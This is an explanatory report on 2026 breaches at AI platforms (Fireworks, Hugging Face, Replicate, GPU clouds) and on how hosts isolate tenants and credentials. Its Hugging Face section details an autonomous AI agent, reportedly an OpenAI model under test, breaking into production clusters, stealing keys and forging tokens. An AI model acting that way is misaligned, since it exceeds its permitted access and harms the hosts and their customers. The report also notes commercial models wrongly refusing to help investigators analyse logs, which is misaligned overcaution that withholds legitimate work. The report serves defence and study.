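The company in Case A lost its Bedrock key through a vendor that held a copy. Many AI platforms keep copies of their customers' keys, because a job that calls a model at Anthropic or reads files on AWS needs a credential for that service. An intruder who breaks into the platform can collect keys to its customers' accounts on other services, and the platform can't cancel keys it didn't issue.

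Fireworks AI, one of these platforms, runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, and offers tools for training and evaluating them. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that it has more than 10,000 customers. Intruders breached Fireworks twice in October 2026, and Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an incident of their own to the company.

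### Two intrusions, eighteen days apart

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to the company's first bulletin, as described in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached environment variables (the settings a program reads when it starts) in evaluation jobs belonging to a limited number of customers. These variables included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. At that point, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic (the prompts sent to a model and its answers).

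Fireworks brought in Unit 42 to investigate and, on November 9, issued a second bulletin describing a considerably more serious breach than the first had. Fireworks said the intruder had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists addresses, invoices, account balances and usage records among the billing data.

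The bulletin also disclosed the second intrusion. On October 23, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had its own security incident. The next day, an intruder reached the machines through that provider and ran an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, cites a person familiar with the matter who said tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and, according to 杨, has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25.

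In the second intrusion, Fireworks was itself a tenant of a cloud provider. A customer that had carefully reviewed Fireworks' access policies would still have depended on that provider, and on how Fireworks separated its development machines from customer data. That separation evidently had a gap, since a workload on those machines led to customer data.

Fireworks doesn't store payment card numbers. It has found no impact on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). These products don't retain prompts and answers by default, and Fireworks has no evidence that any leaked from them.

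This assurance is limited, because zero retention for live requests does not protect data that a tenant has stored with Fireworks for another purpose. Notion had used Fireworks for classification jobs as well as live requests, and the intruders got its users' chat transcripts from a dataset. After the intrusions, Fireworks suspended self-service uploads and downloads of datasets for batch jobs and training.

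Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first got the company's internal credentials. It blames a financially motivated group that sells stolen model access, but nobody outside the investigation has confirmed this. Reports of the bulletin differ on whether Fireworks blames the group for both intrusions. 杨 says it does, while Claims Journal says Fireworks blamed the group only for the first and gave no information about who carried out the second.

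### Uber: a valid credential and no alert

The intruder read Uber's data on October 7, the day after Fireworks started to contain the first intrusion. Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber cut its data connections.

Accounts of what the intruder entered differ. David, who links to the notice Uber filed in Iowa, says the data was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, and that the intruder used the vendor's valid credentials. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* describes it as Uber's account with the provider. The difference matters because Uber could set its own network rules and alerts in an environment it had built, but would mostly depend on Fireworks if it only had an account there. David's version seems more likely, since it also explains why Uber had alerts that could have gone off.

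The alerts didn't go off, so detection was the control that failed, probably because using a valid credential to read data it gives access to looks like normal activity. As in Case A, an alert would have had to compare the activity with the vendor's usual pattern. A network condition would have helped only if the intruder connected from outside Fireworks' systems.

The stolen data included drivers' licence details. Breach notices cover about 7,870 people in three states, but Uber has given no overall total. It has found no misuse so far and is offering the drivers free credit monitoring.

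Uber might also have escaped if Fireworks had warned it sooner. On October 6 Fireworks knew that someone was misusing its credentials but may not have known which customers were at risk. It could still have told every customer that had given it access to outside data to suspend that access. Some of those warnings would have been unnecessary, and customers' jobs would have stopped for a few days, but the intruder would have had less time to use what they had found.

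### Cursor: four steps from a storage key to developers' machines

Cursor makes a code editor with AI agents that write and run code. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, traces the intrusion from one key:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage bucket. Fireworks exposed the key, and the intruder copied data from the bucket. It held agent traces, which are records of what coding agents did, mostly from 2025. Cursor had permission to use these sessions for training.
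2. A few traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The intruder used them to enter online business tools that Cursor's staff relied on.
3. Those tools gave access to archived source code, customer support emails and some credentials that users had sent to the support team.
4. On October 29, with a credential stolen from Cursor's internal data, the intruder put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace.

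The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. Anthropic's product had no flaw, and the public source that supplies the marketplace's extensions never held the malware. Cursor's *Security notice* of October 29 named one tampered version, but the November update names two, so a user who checked only the first notice could have missed an infection. Cursor also warns that uninstalling the extension may not be enough to clean a machine.

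The key to the bucket was reasonably well restricted, since it was read-only and opened a store that Cursor had created for sharing. The failure was in redaction, the removal of secrets from the data before sharing it. This exposed the API credentials of fewer than 0.01% of customers, but even a few credentials can be enough for an intruder.

Redaction is a weak last line of defence because it has to succeed every time. Suppose a collection of traces contains n secrets, and the redaction software misses each one with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

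1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If the software misses one secret in a thousand, a collection with 1,000 secrets has a 63% chance of leaking at least one, and a collection with 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. These numbers are invented, but for the same reason, a company that shares millions of lines of agent activity should probably assume that some credentials remain.

Expiry dates would have been a second safeguard. Most of the traces dated from 2025, so the credentials that still worked in October 2026 had probably been valid for many months. A one-hour token in one of those traces would have expired long before the intruder found it.

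Cursor has since moved its model traffic off Fireworks, replaced the credentials across its internal systems, and begun scanning its code repositories for secrets. It has also restricted more credentials to the networks where they should be used. This restriction would have stopped the intruder at step 1 if they had used the bucket key from an unfamiliar network. Cursor accepts a share of the responsibility, which seems right because Fireworks lost the first key but Cursor had left the others in the data.

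### Notion: data that no key of its own protected

Notion makes a digital workspace for notes and documents. It used Fireworks to run open models and to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes how Fireworks disclosed the breach in stages. On the evening of November 2, Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have reached customer data. On November 8, it confirmed the final dataset, which included real chat transcripts.

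The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. For most of these, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also left out the results of tool calls, such as documents the AI had looked up. Removing this information was a useful precaution, but it can't hide a name or password that somebody typed into the chat, so Notion advises affected customers to replace any credentials they pasted into Notion AI during the period.

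Notion had no key to restrict, because Fireworks already held the transcripts. Fireworks failed to isolate the stored data, a control only it could provide. Notion controlled how much data it sent and how long it left it there. If it had deleted each batch of chats after classifying them, the intruders could have taken only the latest batch. The deletion on November 4 came after the theft, so it protected Notion only against another theft.

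### Who held whose credentials

| Credential | Who exposed it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks' internal credentials | Fireworks, in a way it hasn't explained | Secrets in customers' evaluation jobs, and account data |
| API keys and tokens that customers had stored | Fireworks | Potentially, the customers' accounts with other companies |
| Fireworks' credentials for Uber's data | Fireworks | Drivers' licence details |
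| Cursor's storage key | Fireworks | Agent traces |
| Credentials inside the traces | Cursor, in data it shared with Fireworks | Cursor's business tools |
| A credential in Cursor's internal data | Cursor | The extension cache, and through it users' machines |

Notion is missing from the table because its account describes stolen data and no stolen Notion credential.

The table may describe more than one attack. As David points out, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the three customers' incidents. Uber's date fits the first attack, since the theft took place on October 7. Notion heard only on November 2, after both attacks, and Cursor doesn't say when the intruder first used its key. One group could have carried out all of it, or sold what it found to another group, as the groups in Google's LLMjacking research do.

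The chain of access in the Cursor case is similar to the chains of roles on SageMaker, except that it crosses company boundaries. Neither company could have mapped the whole chain before the theft. Cursor could have listed every permission in its own accounts without learning how well Fireworks protected the bucket key, and Fireworks had no reason to know that the bucket contained credentials for Cursor's other tools.

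### Twelve platforms in a month

Read and McCarthy counted nine AI developer platforms that had disclosed incidents by October 30. Fireworks was the earliest, followed by Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. By November 3 they had counted twelve, adding Trigger.dev, Chainstack and Nvidia's Brev.

The companies report different causes for the breaches. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI attribute their incidents to stolen credentials. Lightning AI had also suffered an earlier attack through its software supply chain. Railway's preliminary explanation is that the intruder gained extra permissions in the systems that build customers' programs. Warp suspects an outside vendor, and OpenCode blames an old system. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs that an "agent swarm", or many AI agents, took part in the attack. This would help explain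 how so many platforms with different weaknesses were breached in one month, although most have published few technical details.

According to public reports, the intruders in these attacks all looked for stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. A platform that stores variables for thousands of tenants holds far more of these credentials than any one tenant does, and the resale market makes each one easy to sell.

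Environment variables often hold other secrets too. Read and McCarthy mention an alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys the victim had stored on Railway, and OpenCode users who reported bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars. These accounts come from social media, so they are of little use for estimating total losses. Zeabur is closing, so its tenants have to find a new host as well as replace their keys.

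### Braintrust and Comet

The October wave had a precedent at Braintrust, which sells observability software that records how a company's AI applications behave and helps developers test them. Braintrust stores its customers' keys for model providers so that it can run tests for them. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that on May 4, 2026, the company found suspicious activity in one of its AWS accounts, which held such keys.

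Braintrust locked the account and told customers to replace their keys. According to SecurityWeek, it confirmed that the incident had affected at least one customer, and three others reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI providers. Braintrust warned the administrators of every organisation with stored provider keys, even though it had found no wider exposure. Such an early, broad warning might have helped Uber. Braintrust also let customers confirm that they had replaced each stored secret by checking its timestamp.

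Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security said Braintrust had likely stored keys belonging to Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion, Ramp and Stripe. If that is correct, two of Notion's AI vendors had security incidents within six months. Comet, which also held customers' model keys, had an incident in October. Tenants can reduce this risk somewhat by choosing vendors well, but any company that uses five or ten such services should expect one of them to lose a key eventually.

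### What a platform could do instead of storing keys

The best alternative for calls to a model host is workload identity federation, in which the platform acts as the issuer and signs a statement for each tenant's job. An intruder who copied an evaluation job's environment variables would then get a token that expires within about an hour, and the platform would hold no long-lived key.

An intruder who controls the platform itself could still get new tokens. But a tenant can end this access by deleting one rule at the model host, without having to work out how many copies of a key exist.

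Delegated access suits stored data, such as Cursor's traces. The tenant creates a role in its own cloud account and allows the vendor to assume it for short sessions. On AWS, the tenant can require an external ID, a value the vendor assigns to each customer and sends with every request. Without one, another customer of the same vendor might trick the vendor into using the tenant's role. The tenant can limit the role to a single folder and see each session in its own log.

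For services that accept only a long-lived key, the platform can at least make the secret write-only. The tenant can set or replace the key, but nobody, including the platform's own staff, can read it back through the website or the API. This protects the key if an employee's login is stolen. It wouldn't necessarily have helped at Fireworks, because a job needs the key in readable form while it runs, and the intruder reached the variables that jobs used.

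A stronger version keeps the key out of the job. The job sends its request to a proxy, a separate program on the platform that adds the key and forwards the request to the model host. Code inside the job can use the key but can't copy it. The proxy can also block requests to unapproved destinations and stop a job that makes too many calls. The proxy becomes the most sensitive part of the platform, because an intruder would have to break into it to get the keys. But it is much easier to guard than thousands of jobs running customers' code.

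### Why tenants still hand over long-lived keys

Pasting a key into a form takes a minute and works with almost every service. Federation requires an administrator at the tenant, a platform that can sign statements and a destination that accepts them. A developer who wants to compare six models quickly may have none of these, so an evaluation platform that required federation would lose that developer to one that accepts keys.

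Sometimes the tenant can't create a narrow credential. Scott Piper of Wiz studied storage services that imitate Amazon S3 from six cloud companies, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec, and found that only Cloudflare, DigitalOcean and Nebius let a customer limit a key to reading or to particular buckets. A tenant of Crusoe, Vultr or Lambda Labs that wants to share one folder of training data with a vendor has to give it a much more powerful key. Only DigitalOcean and Nebius offer logs of who read or changed the stored files, so customers of the other four would struggle to find out what a thief had taken.

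A tenant that has to hand over a long-lived key can still limit the damage by creating a separate key for each vendor, applying the limits that would have helped in Case A, and keeping a record of which vendor holds which key. David recommends practising how to cut off a vendor, which is sensible because the first attempt may break applications that nobody knew depended on that vendor. Cursor had to disable some of its features while it dealt with the intrusion.

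## Hugging Face in 2024 and 2026: customers' files running on shared machines

The Fireworks intruders started with stolen internal credentials, but intruders at Hugging Face only had to upload a file to get in. Hugging Face hosts the best-known public collection of AI models and datasets, and it also runs and processes them on its own machines. Some of these files contain instructions that a computer carries out when it opens them, so a platform that loads its customers' files may run code written by strangers.

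### How a model or dataset can be a program

A model is mostly a long list of numbers, and a file that held only numbers would be fairly safe to open. But many models come as pickle files, a format from the programming language Python that can save almost anything a program has in memory. To rebuild what was saved, Python follows instructions chosen by whoever made the file, and these can include running commands on the machine.

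Safetensors, a format developed at Hugging Face, avoids this by storing the numbers without any instructions. Hugging Face also scans pickle files and labels the ones that look dangerous, but in 2024 it would still run a labelled model on its own machines if a user asked. It said it had considered banning pickle but chose a "middle ground" because many people still used the format, often for low-risk tests. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) still described pickle files as a pervasive security problem. The company's scanner allows only operations from an approved list, which is safer than searching for known bad ones because an attacker can't get past it by using a dangerous operation that nobody has identified yet.

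Datasets can carry code too. Some come with a loader, a small program that reads the data into a usable form. Others have only a configuration file, which can still be dangerous if the platform evaluates expressions in it or uses it to decide which files to open. In the latter case, a customer can list the platform's own files instead of the dataset's.

### The identity of a worker machine

A platform usually runs customers' files in containers, which are packages that keep programs on the same machine separate. Kubernetes, a widely used control system, assigns the containers to worker machines in a cluster. Each worker needs its own identity to join the cluster and fetch software.

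On the large clouds, a program can get the worker's temporary credentials from a local metadata service without a password. The service identifies the machine but not the program making the request. Unless the host blocks access to the service, a customer's code can get the credentials and make requests as the worker, with permissions the host meant for its own software.

Customers can narrow the permissions of an execution role on a platform such as SageMaker, but they normally can't see or change a worker's identity. Only the host can prevent customers' code from reaching that identity.

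### Wiz's test of Hugging Face

In 2024, researchers at Wiz took a legitimate language model, added code that would run when a machine loaded it, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model. When they used the platform to run the model, their code ran in a container on a shared cluster.

The container could reach the metadata service, so the researchers obtained the worker's identity. They used it to list the other containers in the cluster and to read secrets. They showed that these secrets would let them get further into the system. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models.

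The researchers also tested Spaces, where customers host AI applications. Finished applications ran in well-isolated containers, but the step that built them was less isolated. The researchers could use that step to reach an internal registry that stored many customers' software images. Their access wasn't limited to their own images, so they could have replaced another customer's application with a tampered copy.

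Wiz recommended blocking containers' access to the metadata service, requiring authentication on internal registries, and running untrusted models in a sandbox. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and had separated the areas where it uses models from the rest of its systems. It also adopted Wiz's products for finding vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes, so Wiz had a commercial interest in the partnership the two companies were announcing.

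### A shared network at Replicate

Replicate runs models that customers upload as containers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a similar test there, which Wiz reported to Replicate in January 2024. This time the container had no identity in the cluster and no special rights over the machine it ran on, so the researchers couldn't easily take over that machine.

The researchers got further because their container shared a network with the director, a Replicate program that gave the model its instructions and held credentials for Replicate's internal systems. The director's traffic was unencrypted, and their container had permission to read and insert raw network traffic. They sent commands to the queue that held customers' requests without finding its password, by using a connection on which Replicate's software had already logged in.

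The queue served several customers and contained their prompts. The researchers used a second account of their own as the victim, intercepted a prompt and its answer, and showed they could change the answer. For a hospital, an altered discharge summary could be worse than a leaked one, because a doctor might act on the altered text.

*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, says the company knew it needed to encrypt this traffic but thought its network isolation gave it more time. It hadn't noticed that the two containers shared a network. On February 2, less than a day after Wiz suggested it, Replicate removed the containers' raw network permissions, which was enough to stop the attack. By February 20, it had encrypted all internal traffic from model containers. Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness.

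### July 2026: from a dataset to most of the clusters

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI later said that its models, which it was testing at the time, were responsible, according to Axios (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*).

Hugging Face's first announcement counted more than 17,000 recorded events. On July 27 it published a much more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) puts the total at about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) uses the full account to trace the controls that failed:

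1. **Dataset processing.** A malicious dataset made a worker return some of its own files, including environment variables that held AWS keys and a database password. A second flaw, in how the platform handled templates in the configuration, let the agent run code. Hugging Face did have a list of permitted web addresses, which blocked an earlier attempt, but the list didn't cover files already on the machine.
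2. **The worker's identity.** The agent's code could reach the metadata service and collect the worker's credentials, as Wiz's code had in 2024.
3. **Permissions in the cluster.** A storage component was allowed to create containers anywhere in the cluster, and no rule rejected containers that had full control of their machine. The agent used the component's permission to take over a worker, and then spread to eleven of them, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) reports.
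4. **Stored secrets.** One object in the cluster's secret store held 136 keys, and the agent obtained all of them by reading it once.
5. **Access to other clusters.** One of those keys belonged to an internal access broker. Hugging Face had given the broker the same administrator credential on many clusters, so the agent took control of two within a second and went on to reach most of the others.

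The agent first read a cluster credential at 10:10 on Saturday, July 11, and had administrator rights on the two clusters by 22:43. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of its 17,600 actions failed. It averaged about 160 actions an hour over the whole campaign, so it could fail often and still make progress. A host can't rely on attackers lacking the patience to find and combine five modest weaknesses.

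Delinea, which sells identity security products, argues that the agent never had to defeat an authentication control. This is mostly true inside the cluster, where the agent used credentials it had found or permissions that Hugging Face had already granted. But Delinea exaggerates when it says ten of the twelve steps were reads, since its own step-by-step chart labels only four that way. The intrusion also depended on two ordinary software flaws at the start.

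### What the agent reached, and what Hugging Face repaired

The agent opened no customer content except five datasets, whose names suggest that they contained cybersecurity test problems and solutions. It also read operational records of searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

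The agent's goal limited the damage more than Hugging Face's controls did. An intruder with administrator rights on most of the clusters could presumably have taken private models too. The agent was also fairly cautious. According to Delinea, it sent every destructive cloud command in a test mode that simulates the result without changing anything.

Hugging Face closed both routes through dataset processing, rebuilt the affected workers, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept and blocked all customer and internal workloads from the metadata service. The monitoring system had correctly connected the signs of an attack but hadn't escalated them, so Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

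During the investigation, commercial models unexpectedly refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another host, which is a good reason for any company with sensitive logs to have such a model ready.

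### Would the 2024 advice have helped?

| Control discussed in 2024 | In place in July 2026? | Likely effect on the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Block containers from the metadata service | Not for all workloads | Closes the agent's route to the worker's identity |
| Run untrusted files in a sandbox | Not effectively for datasets, which a production container with secrets processed | Leaves the agent with few credentials to find |
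| Require authentication on internal registries | Unclear, though the images were clean | Little, because the agent didn't need to replace an image |
| Scan pickle files | Already in use in 2024 | None, because the agent got in through a dataset's configuration |

The clearest missed opportunity was blocking the metadata service, which Wiz recommended in 2024 and Hugging Face applied to every workload only after the 2026 intrusion. The company had said it resolved Wiz's findings, and that may be true of the service Wiz tested, which runs models. The agent entered through the service that processes datasets, which Hugging Face may not have checked.

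Delinea calls this block the most valuable single fix in the chain. It would have forced the agent to find another route, but the agent had already taken AWS keys and a database password from the worker's environment variables. A proper sandbox would probably have helped more, because a container can process strangers' datasets without most of those secrets.

trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* argues that this type of weakness had been documented since 2024. That is fair for the general problem of customers' files running as code. But the 2024 recommendations didn't cover everything that went wrong. Hugging Face also needed to split up the 136 keys and give each cluster a separate administrator credential, and these changes would have limited the intrusion even after the agent had taken over a worker.

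### What tenants could do

Tenants could do very little about either problem because both were failures of isolation. In 2026, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

The 136 keys included a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, and the agent made valid tokens with it. Replacing tokens would not have ended the agent's access, because it could make new ones. Only Hugging Face could end that access, by replacing the signing key. Hugging Face saw the agent use the forged tokens only to read the agent's own private datasets.

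Limiting tokens in advance is more useful. In an earlier incident, Hugging Face suspected that someone had accessed secrets stored in Spaces. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company revoked the affected tokens and encouraged users to switch to fine-grained ones, which work only for chosen resources, such as the one model that an application reads.

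Tenants have more control over files they download. They can choose Safetensors, avoid pickle files in production, and open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine that holds no credentials. These precautions also protect against the malicious models that Unit 42 and Aqua Security tested on Vertex AI and SageMaker.

Customers are also responsible for services they publish themselves. The agent ran its attack from a code-running service that a customer of another platform, Modal, had left open to the internet. The customer could have kept the agent out by requiring a credential. Hugging Face later corrected its account to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised, according to Forlini.

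## A test of 25 GPU clouds: how well hosts separate their customers

Researchers, and then an intruder, exposed the weak barriers at Hugging Face by getting through them. From April to July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates GPU clouds, looked for similar weaknesses in 32 clusters (groups of connected servers) from 25 providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that on some platforms the testers could see information about other customers. On one, they could run programs in another customer's environment.

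### How the tests worked

The testers had an ordinary customer's access and looked only for weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years. Mostly they compared the installed software with the oldest version that is safe to run, and checked whether the host had configured its systems correctly. To demonstrate the attack on another tenant, they used a second account of their own as the victim.

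The testers told every provider what they had found and how to fix it, and allowed 90 days. Before the deadline, each provider had confirmed a fix in writing or the testers had verified one. Some providers were slow or confrontational, and SemiAnalysis then told their customers, prospective customers and investors about the problems.

The exposed information belonged to banks, telecoms companies, universities, research institutions, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies. For the agency, the detailed account describes monitoring data, such as how busy its machines were, but no documents. The provider fixed that problem within a week.

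Nanos and colleagues don't name the providers with the serious faults or say how many clusters had each fault, so nobody can check the "most" in their title. In *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't*, Hedgehog, which sells network isolation, treats the results as proof that somebody always makes a mistake, but that claim also needs a count to support it.

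SemiAnalysis also sells research on the companies it rates, and the article advertised a ratings report that came out three weeks later. That report, *ClusterMAX 3.0* by Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026), reviews 77 providers and gives medals to 19. But vCluster, whose software was involved in the worst case, accepts SemiAnalysis's account of it. The providers had also supplied their clusters to be rated, so they had a strong incentive to present them well.

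### The layers a host has to secure

| Layer, from the bottom up | What it separates | What a neighbour may get if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | Tenants from the hardware's remote controls | Details of other tenants' servers, and possibly control of them |
| Ordinary network | One tenant's traffic from another's | A connection to other tenants' machines |
| InfiniBand network | Groups of GPU servers from each other | Names of other tenants' machines, and possibly the network's settings |
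| Storage permissions | One tenant's disks and folders from another's | Information about stored data, and possibly the data |
| Virtual machines and containers | Programs that share a server | Control of the server and whatever runs on it |
| Kubernetes network rules | Services that share a cluster | Other tenants' prompts, answers and credentials |
| Monitoring dashboards | One tenant's logs and measurements from another's | Project names, workloads and usage |

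A management controller is a separate computer in each server that lets the host monitor, restart or reinstall the server remotely. Some hosts had left the controllers' network open to tenants. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, part of its requirements for AI clouds, calls for a dedicated network for the controllers that staff can reach only through a hardened gateway.

Many GPU servers contain NVIDIA BlueField network cards, which have their own processor, memory and operating system. Hosts often use these cards to run the firewall that separates tenants. By default, the card trusts the server's administrator. On a GPU cloud that administrator is often the tenant, so the tenant may be able to reach the firewall meant to contain it. A stricter mode closes this connection between the server and the card, but the testers found it open on at least one server in an early check of a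 handful of providers.

On the ordinary network, which also connects servers to the internet, the host should give each customer a separate virtual network. Some hosts had not done this. Nanos and colleagues also list two storage faults: some storage servers didn't enforce permissions properly, and some customers could reach the shared storage network underneath their own virtual network. They describe both as ways to see metadata, meaning information about other customers' systems, so they may not have opened anybody's files.

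### Two mistakes on InfiniBand

InfiniBand is a fast network that lets many GPU servers work on one model together. The host uses keys to divide it into partitions. According to NVIDIA, these keys are access tokens and don't encrypt anything. A partition key controls which machines can find each other, and a management key stops tenants from changing the settings of network devices.

One provider had created a new partition for the testers but left the default partition active. The testers could therefore see 532 machine names and network endpoints, including those of other customers. They went no further. The finding apparently comes from an earlier test in November 2025. The provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or reword the sentence about it, because it could damage the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the test's date.

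Another provider's mistake broke isolation and also left the testers' four machines unable to reach each other over InfiniBand, though they could find 80 machines on the network. The provider hadn't set a management key either, which it blamed on the rush to get the cluster ready.

These mistakes are easy to make when setting keys by hand. NVIDIA now offers preset security profiles that configure the keys automatically and cut the work from hours or days to minutes. Even correct keys may not be enough when tenants have full administrative rights on their servers. Oracle found it needed controls that InfiniBand doesn't provide as standard.

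### Why a container is a weak barrier

Programs in separate containers on the same machine share the core of one operating system. A flaw in that core, or in the software that sets up the containers, can let a program escape its container and take control of the machine. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so an intruder also has to defeat the software that divides the physical machine.

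GPUs add a weak point because a container can only use one through outside software. Many AI platforms depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit for this. Before a container starts, the toolkit runs a program with full administrative rights on the machine. In 2025, researchers at Wiz found that this program accepted settings from the container's author, who could use them to run code with the same rights.

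Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10. To exploit it, a malicious customer needed only to upload and run a container. Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix on July 15. It was the second such flaw Wiz had found in the toolkit in two years. Wiz recommends never relying on containers as the only barrier between tenants.

At least nine months after the fix, SemiAnalysis's testers used this flaw to escape from containers at several providers. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so the testers gained control of the virtual machine but not the physical server. They didn't try to go further. Their summary also mentions escapes from virtual machines, but they describe only the container escapes in detail.

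Software versions varied within companies as well as between them. In one comparison, Microsoft's Azure passed all four checks and an unnamed provider failed all four, but another Azure environment had an outdated NVIDIA driver. Tenants should therefore check the specific product they rent, even from a well-known host.

### When several weaknesses combine

In the most serious case, the provider used vCluster, which gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane, so a tenant can manage its programs as if it had a private cluster. But all the tenants' containers ran on the same servers.

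The testers first noticed that they could see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the physical machines. They then found three more problems:

- The software was more than two years out of date.
- The provider didn't properly enforce a default-deny network rule, which blocks connections between containers unless the host allows them.
- The Kubernetes agent on every server, which starts and stops containers, was reachable from the internet.

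Together these gave the testers three possible ways to get another tenant's credentials and run programs in its environment. They built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon. It took several reminders over a few months to get everything fixed.

Another tenant on this cluster was a well-known company that sold access to open models, including through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs. Any tenant could have used the same weaknesses to read the prompts that this company's customers sent. A tenant might also have been able to change the answers, as Wiz did in its test of Replicate. If a customer's coding agent ran commands without asking for approval, an attacker could have used an altered answer to take over the customer's computer, even if the customer had never heard of the GPU cloud.

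vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) argues that the provider misconfigured the product. The provider had used "Shared Nodes", which vCluster recommends only for teams inside one company. For customers who don't trust each other, its documentation recommends "Private Nodes", which give each tenant its own servers or virtual machines. The host also has to put them on separate networks.

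vCluster is right that a separate control plane doesn't isolate the programs themselves. But Private Nodes became generally available only in August 2025, less than a year before the tests. The provider's software was over two years old, so it had probably chosen Shared Nodes before the safer option existed. Its clearer failure was to keep running that design, without updates, after a better one became available. vCluster also notes that CoreWeave once used Shared Nodes for its customers and eventually built its own Kubernetes service to get stronger isolation.

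### A dashboard that hid data without protecting it

Another provider's dashboard showed the testers a different customer's machine alongside their own four. The provider corrected the display, but the testers found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every customer's logs and measurements, so customers were separated only on the screen.

With that key, the testers could see every tenant's project names, storage use, model request counts and firewall measurements, including those of the intelligence agency. They could also see the customers of companies that resold the provider's GPUs. An intruder can use this information to choose a target, and a company can use it to learn a competitor's plans. The provider should have given each tenant's dashboard a key that could read only that tenant's data.

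### Why large AI developers rent whole machines

Large AI developers usually rent bare metal, meaning whole physical servers without the host's virtual machines. They also generally limit the host's staff to read-only access, according to Nanos and colleagues. If a server has only one tenant, a program that escapes from a container exposes only that tenant's work on that server.

Restricting the host's access addresses a different risk, that an intruder will reach customers' servers through the host. At the provider with the broken InfiniBand network, one of the host's keys gave full administrative access to every server in the cluster, so anyone who stole it could have entered them all. In October, an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through the cloud provider that ran them.

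Bare-metal servers still rely on shared networks, storage and management controllers. They also carry a risk from the previous tenant, who had full control of the server and may have altered it. Reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't remove changes made to the computer inside the network card. NVIDIA requires hosts to erase all drives between tenants, clear the GPU memory and reset the server's start-up software. The testers recommend reinstalling the network card's software as well.

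A hospital that needs one GPU to summarise letters can't easily justify renting a whole server, and it would have to maintain the software itself. The host's staff could still open the server and tamper with it.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing uses features of the processor to keep the host's own software from reading a tenant's data. Ordinary encryption protects stored data and data on a network, but a program normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Suppose the hospital wants to run its model on a rented server without letting the host read patients' letters:

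1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the host's software never receives. The GPU starts in a matching mode, which encrypts its connections to the processor and to other GPUs.
2. The processor measures the software it loads, producing a kind of fingerprint.
3. The hospital's key server sends a random number as a challenge. The processor and the GPU each return a signed report that includes their measurements and the number. The number stops the host from passing off an old report as new.
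4. The key server checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, and compares the measurements with those of the software the hospital approved.
5. If everything matches, the key server releases the key that decrypts the model and the letters. If the host has altered the software, the measurements differ and the key server refuses.

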